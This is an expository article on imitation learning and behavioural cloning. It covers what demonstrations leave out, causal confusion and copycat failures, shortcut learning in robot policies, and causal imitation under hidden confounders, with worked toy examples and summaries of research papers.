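# Learning from human outputs without the hidden search that produced them

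## What does a demonstration record, and what does it leave out?

In imitation learning, a machine learning system learns a task from examples of someone doing it. Engineers have used it since the 1980s to build programs that steer cars and fly simulated aircraft. Large language models learn in a very similar way, by predicting text that people wrote. Most of the examples are finished work, such as a turn of the wheel, a proof or a published paper, and they usually leave out the thinking that came before. A good deal of research now concerns what a learner gets wrong without that thinking and whether anyone can reconstruct it.

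A small number puzzle is enough to see the gap. Combine 3, 4, 5 and 10 to make 42, using each number once and any of the four basic operations. Someone working on it might fill a scrap of paper like this:

- 3 × 4 = 12, 12 × 5 = 60, 60 − 10 = 50
- 10 × 5 = 50, 50 − 4 = 46, 46 − 3 = 43
- 10 × 4 = 40, 5 − 3 = 2, 40 + 2 = 42

Only the last line goes on the solution sheet. The other two go in the bin.

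There are six ways to pick two of the four numbers and four operations to apply to them, so there are 24 possible first moves if the larger number always goes first when subtracting or dividing. Three numbers then remain, which allows 12 second moves, and the final pair allows 4. That makes at most 24 × 12 × 4 = 1,152 sequences, and fewer in the many versions of the game that forbid divisions that leave fractions. The sheet contains one of these sequences, which isn't the only correct one, since (3 + 5) × 4 + 10 also makes 42. Gandhi, Lee and colleagues (2024) count moves the same way in *Stream of Search (SoS)*, where they use this family of puzzles to train language models on whole searches instead of clean solutions.

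### Copying the answer

A demonstration is a recorded example of someone doing a task, usually a series of situations, each paired with the action the person took. On the solution sheet, the first situation is the four numbers and the target, and the first action is 10 × 4. Demonstrations are popular because people can often show how to do things they could never specify. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup.

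A policy is a rule, these days usually a neural network, that takes in a situation and returns an action or a probability for each possible action. Behavioural cloning means training a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from the situation, as an ordinary prediction problem. Yang, Abbeel and colleagues (2022), in *Chain of Thought Imitation with Procedure Cloning*, write its loss, the quantity that training pushes down, as

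$$J_{BC}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)}\left[-\log \pi(a \mid s)\right]$$

Here $s$ is the situation (the "state"), $a$ is the action the demonstrator took, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability the policy gives to that action, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over the demonstrator's state-action pairs, which training estimates from the recorded pairs. An untrained policy that spreads its probability evenly over the 24 first moves gives 10 × 4 a chance of 1/24, for a loss of about 3.2. The loss falls to about 0.7 if that chance rises to one half, and to zero if the policy is certain of the move.

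Nothing else enters the formula. 3 + 5 is a good first move because it starts the other solution, while 3 × 4 is a dead end because 12, 5 and 10 can't be combined to make 42. But training a policy on this one sheet penalizes probability on either move equally.

The same description applies to language models. They handle text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. *Proximal Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) writes the fine-tuning loss in this notation, as the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$. Developers usually train a model this way in two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text, much of it from the web. In supervised fine-tuning, it does the same on a smaller, chosen set of prompts and good answers. The two stages use the same form of loss on very different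 data, and *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes both as behavioural cloning.

Reinforcement learning does change the signal. The model makes its own attempts, a checker gives each one a score called a reward, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise distinguishes fine-tuning, which imitates an expert's answers, from reinforcement learning, which updates the model from its own outputs. On the puzzle, a reward of 1 for reaching 42 and 0 otherwise would treat both solutions alike. But the model has to reach 42 occasionally, or there is nothing to reinforce, so imitation often comes first. Sun and van der Schaar give the example of Go, where winning is easy to define but very hard to achieve through random play, and where the program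 AlphaGo started by learning from human games. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical account of training language models, reports the same need in a search agent, whose output had to be well-formed before anyone could grade it. For qualities that no rule can check, such as helpfulness, developers commonly train a separate reward model on people's choices between two answers.

*What Broke & Why* also claims that a model trained by imitation can at best match its demonstrator. That seems a little too strong. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes early clones built from the logs of people flying a simulated aircraft. It reports a "clean-up effect" in which the learning program removed the pilots' slips and inconsistencies, and the remaining rules flew very smoothly. Copying can therefore remove a demonstrator's noise, but it is much less clear how copying alone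 would produce a better idea than any the demonstrator had.

### When the copy drifts

A cloned policy's own actions also affect which situations it meets next. Pomerleau describes this problem in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, which covers ALVINN, a small network that steered a converted Chevy van by imitating a human driver. A competent driver keeps to the middle of the road, so the demonstrations don't show how to get back from the edge. This is an example of distribution shift, where the situations met in use differ from those in the training data. One mistake takes the policy somewhere unfamiliar, where it is more likely to make another, so the errors compound. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) gives the standard worst case, in which a policy that errs with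 probability $\varepsilon$ in the demonstrator's situations makes as many as $T^2\varepsilon$ mistakes over $T$ steps. With a 1% error rate and 100 steps, that is 100 mistakes, or one at every step, compared with one on average if errors didn't compound.

Both groups found remedies. Pomerleau shifted and rotated each camera image to make 14 extra views of what the camera would see if the van had strayed, and calculated the steering that would bring it back. Ross and colleagues proposed DAgger, in which the learner acts, the expert says what to do in the situations the learner reached, and the learner is retrained with those answers added to the data. With DAgger, mistakes grow only in proportion to $T$, provided the expert could recover quickly from the learner's errors.

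It is not settled how far the formula applies to a given system. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, proved that cloning with the $-\log$ loss can avoid the quadratic growth without querying the expert further, if the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. For robots, whose movements vary continuously, *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) shows that errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task, whereas for discrete tokens they grow at most polynomially. *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026) still applies the quadratic argument to language models that operate websites, because fine-tuning shows them the pages their teacher reached rather than the ones they will reach themselves.

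Foster and colleagues assume in their proof that the policies available to training include the expert's. That assumption is doubtful if the expert consulted a fact missing from the record or searched for longer than the network can. DAgger doesn't help much here, because it fills in missing situations but still records only the expert's actions.

### The thought behind the output

To reason about what is missing, researchers treat it as a hidden variable. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Variational Reasoning for Language Models*, use a formula that, in simplified notation, reads

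$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_z p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z)$$

The problem is $x$, the finished output is $y$, and $z$ is the latent thought, the unrecorded reasoning that led to the output. $p(z \mid x)$ is the chance that someone facing the problem thinks $z$, and $p(y \mid x, z)$ is the chance that someone who has thought $z$ then writes $y$. The sum runs over every possible $z$. For Zhou and colleagues, $z$ is a trace that a model generates. *Reasoning to Learn from Latent Thoughts* (Ruan, Band and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to human writing. It treats web text as the compressed result of a much longer thought process and uses models to infer plausible thoughts from the text.

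Suppose 20% of solvers notice that 42 is close to 40 and look for a 2, and 90% of them produce the solution sheet above. The other 80% try combinations more or less at random, and 5% of them produce the same sheet. Then $p(y \mid x)$ is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.22, and cloning fits only this total. The record would be identical if every solver had guessed and 22% had happened to produce that sheet.

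Models can also write out some reasoning before they answer. A reasoning trace of this kind is a chain of thought. Xiang, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards System 2 Reasoning in LLMs*, asked models of the time, including GPT-4o, to evaluate

$$\frac{(x^2-1)(x+1)}{x^3-x} - \frac{1}{x}$$

at $x = \pi$. Everything cancels and the answer is 1, yet the models failed every time when they had to answer at once. With an instruction to go step by step, they could produce a correct derivation.

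In school algebra, a textbook solution follows roughly the route a person would take to find it. Xiang and colleagues argue that this is not true of hard problems. Their example is the "windmill" problem from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which a line turns about one point of a finite set until it hits another, which becomes the new pivot, and so on forever. Contestants had to decide whether some starting position makes the line use every point infinitely often. The solution takes a few sentences and needs no advanced mathematics. It begins by choosing a line that splits the points into roughly equal halves, and nothing at that stage explains why anyone would want such a line. Most contestants tried standard tools that led nowhere, while those who succeeded did so by experimenting with the geometry. The solution is easy to find online, but there is little discussion of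 why the standard tools fail.

The solution sheet is odd in the same way, on a smaller scale. Its first line, 10 × 4 = 40, makes sense only to someone who has already seen that 5 − 3 will supply the remaining 2.

### Four omissions

A demonstration can omit the steps that led to the action, the options the person rejected, the information they used, and the values they used to choose between acceptable answers. "The reasoning" is a loose name for all of these. Each omission causes different failures, and a remedy for one may not help with another.

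A learner that isn't shown the steps has to map each problem directly to its answer. Yang and colleagues observe that the "expert" in navigation and game-playing data is often a search program, which produces intermediate results that behavioural cloning discards. The resulting policy usually works on the layouts it was trained on but fails when the layout changes, because it has learned to match answers to pictures without learning a method for finding new answers.

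In a BBC talk, *Is the scientific paper a fraud?*, the biologist Medawar (1964) argued that it is. He accepted that papers report their facts honestly, but objected that they present discovery as observation followed by generalisation, when scientists actually start from a guess and look for evidence that bears on it. If he is right, someone trying to learn research from papers gets a false account of the order of events, which is worse than an incomplete one. Papers also leave out failed attempts. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) report that failed runs accounted for 90.2% of the money spent across 24,008 runs in which AI agents attempted research-engineering tasks. AI runs are an imperfect stand-in for human research, but the proportion suggests how much a clean write-up can omit. A learner that has seen only successes lacks examples of noticing a mistake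 and backing out of it, and may repeat all the earlier failures. On five open-ended tasks, Liu and colleagues found that records of past failures sped agents up, but could also keep a capable agent within the approaches that earlier runs had tried.

Missing information is a separate problem, because even a learner that reasons flawlessly can lack the fact that settled the case. Liu and colleagues checked 23 machine-learning papers against 8,921 requirements that experts had listed for reproducing them, and found that the papers fully specified only 45.4%. Hyperparameters, the settings a researcher fixes before a training run, made up about a quarter of the gaps. Bain and Sammut had the same problem with a flight log that paired each stick movement with the state of the aircraft. A pilot reacts to something seen a second or more earlier, or to something the pilot expects to happen, and nobody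 could tell from the log what that was, so they used an estimated delay. A clone trained on such data will tie the action to whatever the log does contain.

Values are the hardest omission to spot, because a record can look complete without them. The solver may have preferred 40 + 2 to (3 + 5) × 4 + 10 because it is easier to check, because it avoids a bracket, or because it came first. All of these reasons fit the sheet, and they could favour different answers on the next puzzle. Keeping the scrap paper would restore the two failed attempts at 42, but it would not explain why the solver stopped at the first success. Bain and Sammut noted that their clones had no representation of goals and could fail entirely in a situation outside the training data, because they could not choose an action for what it would achieve. In research, as Liu and colleagues point out, each rejection, revision and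 endorsement is evidence of what the researcher counts as good work, and most of that evidence disappears with the drafts. A learner trained on what remains may behave just as its demonstrators did in every familiar case, yet have no basis for choosing when two things they cared about conflict.

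## Why does a learner that copies behaviour pick the wrong cause?

A driving log pairs each camera image with the driver's pedal inputs, but it doesn't record which part of the image made the driver act. Behavioural cloning learns only from correlations, so it can rely on something that accompanies the action without causing it, a fault known as causal confusion.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) gives the standard example. Two networks of the same design learn to copy the same driver. Network A sees the windscreen and the dashboard, which has a light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Network B sees the same picture with the dashboard covered. Both networks fit the recordings well, but only B drives properly on the road. A drives worse despite having more information, because it brakes only when the light is on.

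### Why the light wins

Suppose the log has 1,000 frames, including ten separate spells of braking that last 20 frames each. The rule "brake if the light was on in the previous frame" is wrong on the first frame of each spell, because the light was still off in the frame before. It is also wrong on the first frame after each spell, because the light was still on in the frame before. That makes 20 errors in 1,000 frames, or 98% accuracy, compared with 80% for a rule that never brakes.

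A network that uses only the light also scores well on the cloning loss from the previous section. In 200 of the 1,000 frames, the light was on one frame earlier, and the driver brakes in 190 of them. The light was off one frame earlier in the other 800, and the driver brakes in 10. The network can therefore predict a 0.95 chance of braking if the light was on and 0.0125 if it was off, for an average loss of about 0.09. A network that always predicts the overall braking rate of 0.2 has an average loss of 0.50.

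When the policy drives, its own actions control the light. The car starts with the light off, so the policy doesn't brake, and the light stays off no matter what is in front of the car. If the policy samples from its probabilities instead of taking the most likely action, it will start to brake about once every 80 frames, regardless of what is happening on the road.

A rule based on pedestrians could score 100%, but training doesn't find it because pedestrians are hard to pick out of raw pixels, while a light in a fixed place is easy. Once the network uses the light, it can improve only on the remaining 2% of frames. If it still misjudges pedestrians in 3% of frames, the light is the better predictor. Testing on held-out recordings won't expose the problem, because the driver operated the light in those too.

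### What the learner would need to know

De Haan and colleagues describe the state at each moment as a list of variables. Some of them cause the expert's action, and the rest are nuisance variables. A nuisance variable can still correlate with the action because both depend on the past. In the car, a pedestrian stepped out a moment ago, which made the driver brake, which switched on the light. The same pedestrian is still in the road, which is why the driver is braking now. The previous state and action are a confounder, a common cause that makes two things go together when neither produces the other. (Here the real cause is at least visible to the camera. Causes that the learner never receives are a separate problem.)

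Behavioural cloning learns $p(a \mid s)$, how often the expert took action $a$ in recorded situations like $s$. It needs $p(a \mid do(s))$, how often the expert would take $a$ if someone set the situation to $s$. In the log, the chance of braking given that the light was on is 0.95. If a mechanic rewired the light to come on at random, the driver would ignore it and still brake in 20% of frames, so the chance of braking given $do(\text{light on})$ is 0.2. Handing the car to the clone has much the same effect as rewiring the light, since the light now depends on the clone's decisions instead of the driver's. De Haan and colleagues prove, under some technical assumptions, that a model can match the expert under every such intervention only if it has the right set of causes.

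Statistical methods for finding causes in recorded data don't work well here. One common test checks whether a variable still carries information about the action once the past is known. De Haan and colleagues tried this on MountainCar, a simple control task where a weak car must rock its way out of a valley, with the expert's previous action added to the state as a nuisance variable. Before accounting for the past, the two true causes carried 0.377 and 0.707 bits of information about the expert's action, and the nuisance variable carried 0.654. Given the past, all three fell below 0.03 bits. Because the physics is deterministic, the past already determines the present state, so the test would find no cause for the expert's actions.

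### More information, worse driving

The main experiments in "Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning" used MountainCar, a simulated one-legged robot called Hopper, and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. Both networks in each pair learned from the same demonstrations by an expert, which was a program trained by reinforcement learning. One network could see the expert's previous action, either as an extra number in the state or as a digit in the corner of the screen. The other saw noise in place of the extra number, or the screen without the digit.

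All the networks predicted held-out expert actions almost perfectly. Networks that could not see the previous action approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew, while those that could see it needed many more demonstrations or never caught up. In Pong, the network that could see the digit had a lower validation loss but also a lower score.

A digit in the corner is an artificial example, so de Haan and colleagues also reproduce results from a driving experiment by Wang and colleagues in the near-photorealistic game Grand Theft Auto V. The experiment's networks differed only in whether they received the car's recent path.

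| | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out driving (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 ± 1.79 | 1.30 ± 0.78 |
| Collisions | 6.49 ± 5.72 | 3.38 ± 2.55 |

The network with history predicted the driver's behaviour better than the network without it, but covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions. De Haan and colleagues call this strong evidence of causal confusion. The results match their prediction, but the spread in collisions is wide, and they inferred the cause without testing what the network relied on.

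### Choosing among the possible causes

Their remedy starts by listing the possibilities. Each of $n$ variables either is a cause or isn't, so there are $2^n$ candidate causal graphs. With only a pedestrian and a light to consider, there are four. A graph can be written as a mask $G$, a string of ones and zeros that says which variables the policy may use. They train one network to cover every mask:

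$$\pi_G(s) = f(s \odot G,\ G)$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, which sets the variables that the mask excludes to zero. The network also receives the mask, so it can distinguish an excluded variable from one that happens to be zero. Training draws a new mask at random each time. In the car example, the trained network contains four policies, which use both the pedestrian and the light, only the pedestrian, only the light, or neither.

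The light-only policy does well on the recordings, so choosing among these policies requires new evidence. One way to get it is to run the mixture of policies, pick out the situations where they disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. If the expert brakes for a pedestrian when the dashboard light is off, that counts against the light-only policy. The other way is for the learner to drive each episode with one mask, record the total reward, and treat masks that lead to higher rewards as more likely to be right.

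Trying every mask is impractical with many variables, as 30 variables allow more than a billion masks. De Haan and colleagues therefore fit a linear regression that gives each variable a weight, and use the weights to choose which masks to try next. At the end, they keep the most likely mask.

On MountainCar and Hopper, the learner used trial runs to find the correct causes within tens of episodes. DAgger, which also queries an expert, needed hundreds of queries to reach similar rewards on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, trial runs removed the handicap completely in Pong and UpNDown, but expert queries were ineffective. The researchers suspect that agreeing with the expert is an imperfect stand-in for scoring well.

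The method needs either an expert to query or a reward signal and trial runs that are allowed to fail, and people often turn to demonstrations because they have neither. It also needs variables that can be switched off separately. When the researchers rotated the MountainCar state so that each number mixed causes with irrelevant variables, the reward fell from −140 to −165 with expert queries and from −137 to −145 with trial runs. Images don't come as separate variables, so for the Atari games they first trained another network to compress each screen into 30 or 50 numbers.

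### Remedies that need no trial runs

Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, pointed out that the nuisance variable in all the experiments by de Haan and colleagues was the expert's previous action, and argued that this accounts for many cases in practice. They call it the copycat problem. It arises when the expert's actions change slowly and the learner can work out the last one from recent observations. For example, a driver waiting at a red light brakes in every frame until the light turns green, then accelerates in every frame. A policy that repeats the previous action gets only one of these frames wrong, but when it controls the car, it never sets off.

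To test for it, they measured how well another network could predict an agent's next action from its previous nine actions. In all six simulated robot tasks, the clone was more predictable than the expert it had copied. A two-legged walker fell over because its right knee kept repeating the same movement, and some simulated cheetahs never started moving.

The correction adds an adversary, a second network trained to predict the previous action from the policy's internal features. Training rewards the policy for predicting the expert's action and penalises it when the adversary succeeds. The previous action and the correct next one are usually similar, so removing all information about the previous action would also remove information the policy needs. The adversary therefore also receives the correct next action, so that the policy gains nothing by removing what the two actions have in common.

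On the walker, the average reward rose from 592 to 1,296, compared with 2,428 for the expert. On Hopper, the paper also tests a version with the adversary but without a second component that limits how much information reaches the output. This version's error in predicting held-out expert actions was about ten times that of the ordinary clone, yet it earned more than twice the reward. This is probably the paper's clearest evidence that prediction error is the wrong thing to watch. Plain cloning with history still beat plain cloning without it on five of the six tasks, because the observations left out velocities, which can't be worked out from a single observation. History therefore contains both the shortcut and information that the policy needs. The correction also assumes that someone knows what the nuisance is, and it brought no significant improvement on images.

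Park, Seo and colleagues (2021) tried a less specific approach for images in *Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning*. They found that a cloned Pong player relied on the scoreboard and did badly when they covered it. Their method first trains a network to group the parts of an image that look alike, such as paddles, backgrounds or digits. It then hides whole groups at random while the policy is learning, so the policy can't depend on any one of them.

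On 27 Atari games with the previous action on screen, the mean score rose from 73.2% of human level to 105.6%. The median rose only from 44.1% to 51.2%, so a few games account for much of the gain. In a driving simulator, success at navigating among moving obstacles rose from 18% to 30%. The method doesn't require the nuisance to be known in advance, and it doesn't identify it. It spreads the policy's reliance over everything in view, which is a sensible hedge if the true cause is in view, but leaves the scoreboard with some influence.

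Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) try to remove such variables completely by controlling how each demonstration begins, in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*. If engineers place the pedestrian at a random distance in the first frame, that distance affects both the image and what the driver does next. The brake light in the first frame doesn't depend on anything the engineers set. The algorithm keeps a variable only if some feature of the starting situation is statistically linked to both that variable and the expert's next few actions. They prove that, with enough demonstrations and under their assumptions, it won't discard a true cause. The algorithm needs no reward and no further questions to the expert, but someone must be able to set and record the starting state, and the nuisance must again be separable from everything else. They tested it on two small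 simulated systems, a balancing pole and a two-jointed arm.

### The same fault in larger robot models

Most of that work used small networks trained on one task at a time. Many robot developers now start from vision-language-action models, which turn a camera image and a written instruction into movements. These models learn first from images and text, then from robot demonstrations. The copycat problem remains, but many developers avoid it by building policies without memory. According to *BPP* (2026), a paper on giving robots longer histories, most high-performing policies still act on the current observation alone, because adding earlier ones often makes them worse. *BPP* proposes giving the policy only a few meaningful frames from the past.

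A policy that sees only the present can still pick the wrong cause. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, tested three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot episodes. Told to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently went to pick up a Coke can. Both tasks were in the training data, but different laboratories had recorded them in different scenes. The policies seem to have inferred the task from the look of the scene and ignored the instruction. Researchers now usually call this shortcut learning. As with the brake light, something irrelevant accompanies the action in the recordings but not when the policy is used.

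Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026), in *When Listening Becomes Easier*, measured the effect by fine-tuning several models on two simulated tasks, each filmed from its own viewpoint, and then swapping the viewpoints. When the viewpoints differed most, a widely used model called π0 attempted the task that matched the viewpoint in 99% of the swapped tests, and its successor π0.5 did so in 100%. Neither ever completed the task it had been given. SmolVLA, a much smaller model trained on the same demonstrations, never followed the viewpoint, but it completed the right task in only 10% of tests.

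The data alone don't determine whether a policy takes a shortcut. When Gerigk and colleagues replaced the pretrained vision-language model inside SmolVLA, the policy generally became more prone to shortcuts, even when the replacement had the best general benchmark scores. They then cut connections inside the networks and found that visual cues shift the planned action towards the shortcut in the early layers. In SmolVLA, later layers use the instruction to shift it back. Still, on a physical robot, SmolVLA followed the visual cues in 27.5% of swapped tests when both the colour of a cup and the background matched the task.

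Their remedy resembles the copycat correction. A classifier learns to predict the task from the visual features, while training keeps changing those features to make the prediction fail, so the written instruction becomes the more reliable cue. π0 went from 0% to 48% success on the swapped tests and stopped taking the shortcut. With π0.5, the method worked in two of three training runs, but the model from the third still took the shortcut about 90% of the time. The tests covered only two tasks, and the method needs a task label for every demonstration. *What Matters, When?* (2026), published a month earlier, describes visual robustness in these models as unresolved, and that still seems right.

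### Does more data help?

More of the same data wouldn't help the learner pick the right cause. Ten times as much driving from the same driver would contain 100 braking spells in 10,000 frames, and the light would still predict the pedal 98% of the time.

More varied data can help, depending on what varies. Xing and colleagues work this out for a dataset made of two equal halves with nothing in common. Let $u$ stand for what matters to the task, such as the object and the instruction, and $v$ for what doesn't, such as the viewpoint. They measure how strongly the two go together on a scale from 0 to 1 and get

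$$\bar{I}(u,v) = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

where $C$ is the total variety within the halves, in bits. With one task and one viewpoint in each half, $C$ is 0 and the link is perfect. With four equally common tasks and four equally common viewpoints in each half, $C$ is 8 and the link drops to a third. But the viewpoint still gives away which half an episode came from. To remove that clue, the halves have to overlap.

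Researchers fine-tuned π0 on a real robot arm using demonstrations with two objects, each filmed from its own viewpoint. The model succeeded in only 20% of tests with the viewpoints swapped. Adding demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both viewpoints, raised this to 75%, even though the new demonstrations never showed either original object from its swapped viewpoint. In simulation, adding variety sometimes made performance worse. Going from two viewpoints to ten, with a separate viewpoint for each task, cut one model's success on unfamiliar pairings of task and viewpoint to zero, because every new viewpoint was another clue to the task.

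Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion*, found a similar dependence in a simulated two-armed robot that passes a cube from one hand to the other. During training, six other cubes always lay in the same places. When the researchers removed them, success fell from 89% to 23%. Varying the extra cubes' position and colour during training, but always including six, raised it only to 34%. Also varying their number between one and six raised it to 91%. A version of the 2019 search over causal graphs reached 82% without any new demonstrations, but it still needed trial runs with a reward.

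Synthetic video is an easier source of variety. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) generated copies of real demonstrations with new backgrounds and lighting. On a physical robot picking up a toy against an unfamiliar background, π0's success rate rose from 5% to 85%, with 20 trials for each version. Their robustness score, based on how closely the policy predicts recorded actions in familiar and unfamiliar scenes, was 60 with two synthetic episodes for every real one, 37 with three, 54 with four and 42 with five. They interpret the dip at three as a threshold that can be predicted before training. The scores are so uneven that it seems safer to conclude only that adding more synthetic video eventually stops helping.

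Varied data removes a shortcut when it breaks the particular pairing the policy relies on, so someone has to guess that pairing in advance. This is manageable with two objects and two cameras but much harder for a collection as large as Open X-Embodiment. Xing and colleagues acknowledge that they showed shortcuts exist in that collection without identifying which ones the policies use.

The demonstrator often knows what prompted an action, and a recording could preserve some of that knowledge. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where people looked during demonstrations to steer a cloned policy away from irrelevant features. Combining it with the object-hiding method of Park and colleagues works better than that method alone. Gaze only partly records what prompted an action, because a driver who brakes for a pedestrian may also have just glanced at the dashboard.

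## What happens when the demonstrator knew something the learner cannot see?

A dashboard camera records no sound. Suppose a set of its frames look identical, and the driver braked in the 30% where a horn sounded and drove on in the rest. A network trained on these frames cannot tell from them when to brake, whichever visible features it uses. The horn is a hidden confounder, an unrecorded factor that influenced the driver's action and also affects the result. In the dashboard light example, by contrast, the real cause of braking was visible, but the network relied on something else.

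The cloning loss is lowest, at about 0.61, for a policy that gives braking a probability of 0.3. If the policy samples from its probabilities, it brakes at random and acts correctly 0.3² + 0.7² = 58% of the time. If it always takes the most likely action instead, it never brakes, so it is right 70% of the time but wrong whenever there is a horn. More recordings would only give a better estimate of the 30%. The sampling policy brakes as often as the driver does, so comparing totals wouldn't show that it fails to brake for 70% of the horns.

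### When copying still works

Sometimes the learner can do as well as the demonstrator without observing the missing fact. In the horn example from *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2022), three yes-or-no facts about the traffic in front, behind and to the side determine whether a horn sounds. A learner with no microphone but with cameras on all sides can work out when the driver would have heard a horn, and so matches the driver's perfect score of 1. If the side camera is missing, every possible policy scores 0.5.

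*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) gives a general test for a single decision. The test uses a diagram with an arrow from each factor to whatever it influences, including the expert's action and the outcome. Once the arrows leaving the action are deleted, any remaining link between action and outcome must come from something other than the action's effect. Imitation is certain to match the expert's results if and only if the learner can see a set of variables that, when held fixed, breaks all the remaining links. The learner then copies how often the expert took each action for given values of those variables.

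Their failing example uses drone footage of a highway. A driver reacts to the tail light of the car in front, which the drone can't see from above. The light affects both the driver's acceleration and whether that acceleration is a good idea, so a link remains:

acceleration ← tail light → outcome

The speeds and positions the drone does record can't break it. In a toy version with yes-or-no variables, the clone scores 0.5 and the driver scores 1.

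The diagram passes if we remove the arrow from the tail light to the outcome. Drivers still react to the light, but the outcome now depends only on their acceleration and on the visible speeds and positions. The clone will still react differently from the driver on some occasions, but its overall results will now be the same.

A learner can imitate the expert less well when it uses every visible input. In a simulated version of the highway, the learner could also see whether a car on the left was braking. A policy based only on the speed of the car in front produced nearly the same distribution of outcomes as the expert (a distance of 0.0018). Ordinary cloning, which also used the car on the left, had a distance of 0.2937. That car braked partly for the hidden tail light and partly for the weather, which also affected the outcome. The expert did not react to the weather, but a clone that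 uses the left-hand car as a clue to the tail light does.

The test depends on a correct diagram, including the factors that nobody recorded. Zhang and colleagues show that a problem can fail the test and still permit imitation under its actual probabilities, because the test requires a policy that works for every set of probabilities the diagram allows. This can happen when a visible variable carries the action's whole effect on the outcome, and the learner can choose a policy that gives that variable the same distribution as the expert's did.

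### Several decisions in a row

An imitator can fail at a sequence of decisions even when each decision passes the test on its own. Kumor and colleagues give an example that amounts to a game with two hidden coins, each showing 0 or 1. The expert sees the first coin and copies it. A visible sign then shows 0 if the coins match and 1 if they differ, and the expert copies the sign. A player wins if the two actions agree when the second coin shows 0 and differ when it shows 1, so the expert always wins. An imitator can copy the second step perfectly, but it can't see the first coin and has to guess at the first step. It then wins only half the time, whatever it does at the second step.

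Kumor and colleagues therefore check the last decision first and work backwards, each time redrawing the diagram with the imitator making all the later decisions. A decision passes if visible variables break the remaining links, as before, or if it no longer affects the outcome once the imitator has made its later decisions. For example, a driver who hears a traffic report may pick a lane that the clone would not pick. That does no harm if a visible road sign later lets the clone choose again and the earlier lane makes no difference. Kumor and colleagues prove that this version of the test is also exact.

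### When the hidden factor changes

Suppose engineers now add a microphone to the car but still have only the silent recordings to train on. *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning* (Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues, 2021) studies this situation, in which the learner can see the hidden factor when deployed but not in its training data.

The recordings show braking in 30% of frames. The driver may have been braking for horns, if horns sounded in 30% of frames, or braking whenever there was no horn, if they sounded in 70%. Both explanations fit the same recordings, and a clone that picks the wrong one does the wrong thing in every frame. People would dismiss the second explanation at once because they know what horns are for, but the recordings don't contain that knowledge.

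Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that two policies can fit the data equally well even though one is the best possible and the other the worst. This can happen when the reward depends on the hidden factor and the factor may be more or less common in use than in the data, by an unknown amount. The proof also assumes that the factor has at least as many possible values as there are actions, and that it doesn't affect which state comes next. Under these conditions the expert's policy is non-identifiable, meaning that no quantity of recordings can single it out.

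If the reward doesn't depend on the hidden factor, the difficulty goes away. Any fixed policy that reproduces the expert's overall pattern of states and actions is then optimal, provided every value of the factor it encounters in use also occurred in the demonstrations. A learner that receives the true reward during its own trials can also use the demonstrations despite the shift.

### Separating knowledge from noise

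Some hidden factors influenced the recorded action without the expert knowing about them, and a learner shouldn't copy their effects. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, use airline tickets as an example. Pricing experts set a profit margin using what they know about seasonal demand and coming events. The recorded price also reflects operating costs that the experts didn't know when they set the margin. The data contain neither the demand nor the costs. In symbols,

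$$a_t = \pi_E(s_t, u^o_t) + u^\varepsilon_t$$

where $a_t$ is the recorded action at time $t$, $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy, $s_t$ is the visible state, $u^o_t$ is what only the expert saw and $u^\varepsilon_t$ is noise that nobody saw.

Past prices contain clues to the season, so the learner should use the history. But the noise affects the recorded states as well as the actions, so a clone given the history will learn some of the noise as if the expert had intended it. History caused similar trouble for copycat policies.

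Their solution assumes that the noise at one time is independent of the noise $k$ steps earlier. The history up to that earlier time, $h_{t-k}$, then says nothing about today's noise, though it still helps to predict today's state. Statisticians call a variable like this an instrument. The learner looks for a policy $\pi_h$ whose errors average out to zero for any given older history:

$$\mathbb{E}[a_t - \pi_h(h_t) \mid h_{t-k}] = 0$$

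The algorithm, DML-IL, first trains a model to generate the latest $k$ steps from the older history. It then trains the policy on these generated steps instead of the recorded ones, which breaks the link with the noise.

In a simulated ticket market, ordinary cloning did little better than acting at random, whether or not it was given the history. DML-IL came closest to the expert there, and also in three simulated robot tasks where the expert knew a changing target speed that was missing from the data. Its advantage shrank as the noise lasted longer. When $k$ was 20 in the ticket market, it did about as well as a method that does not infer what the expert saw.

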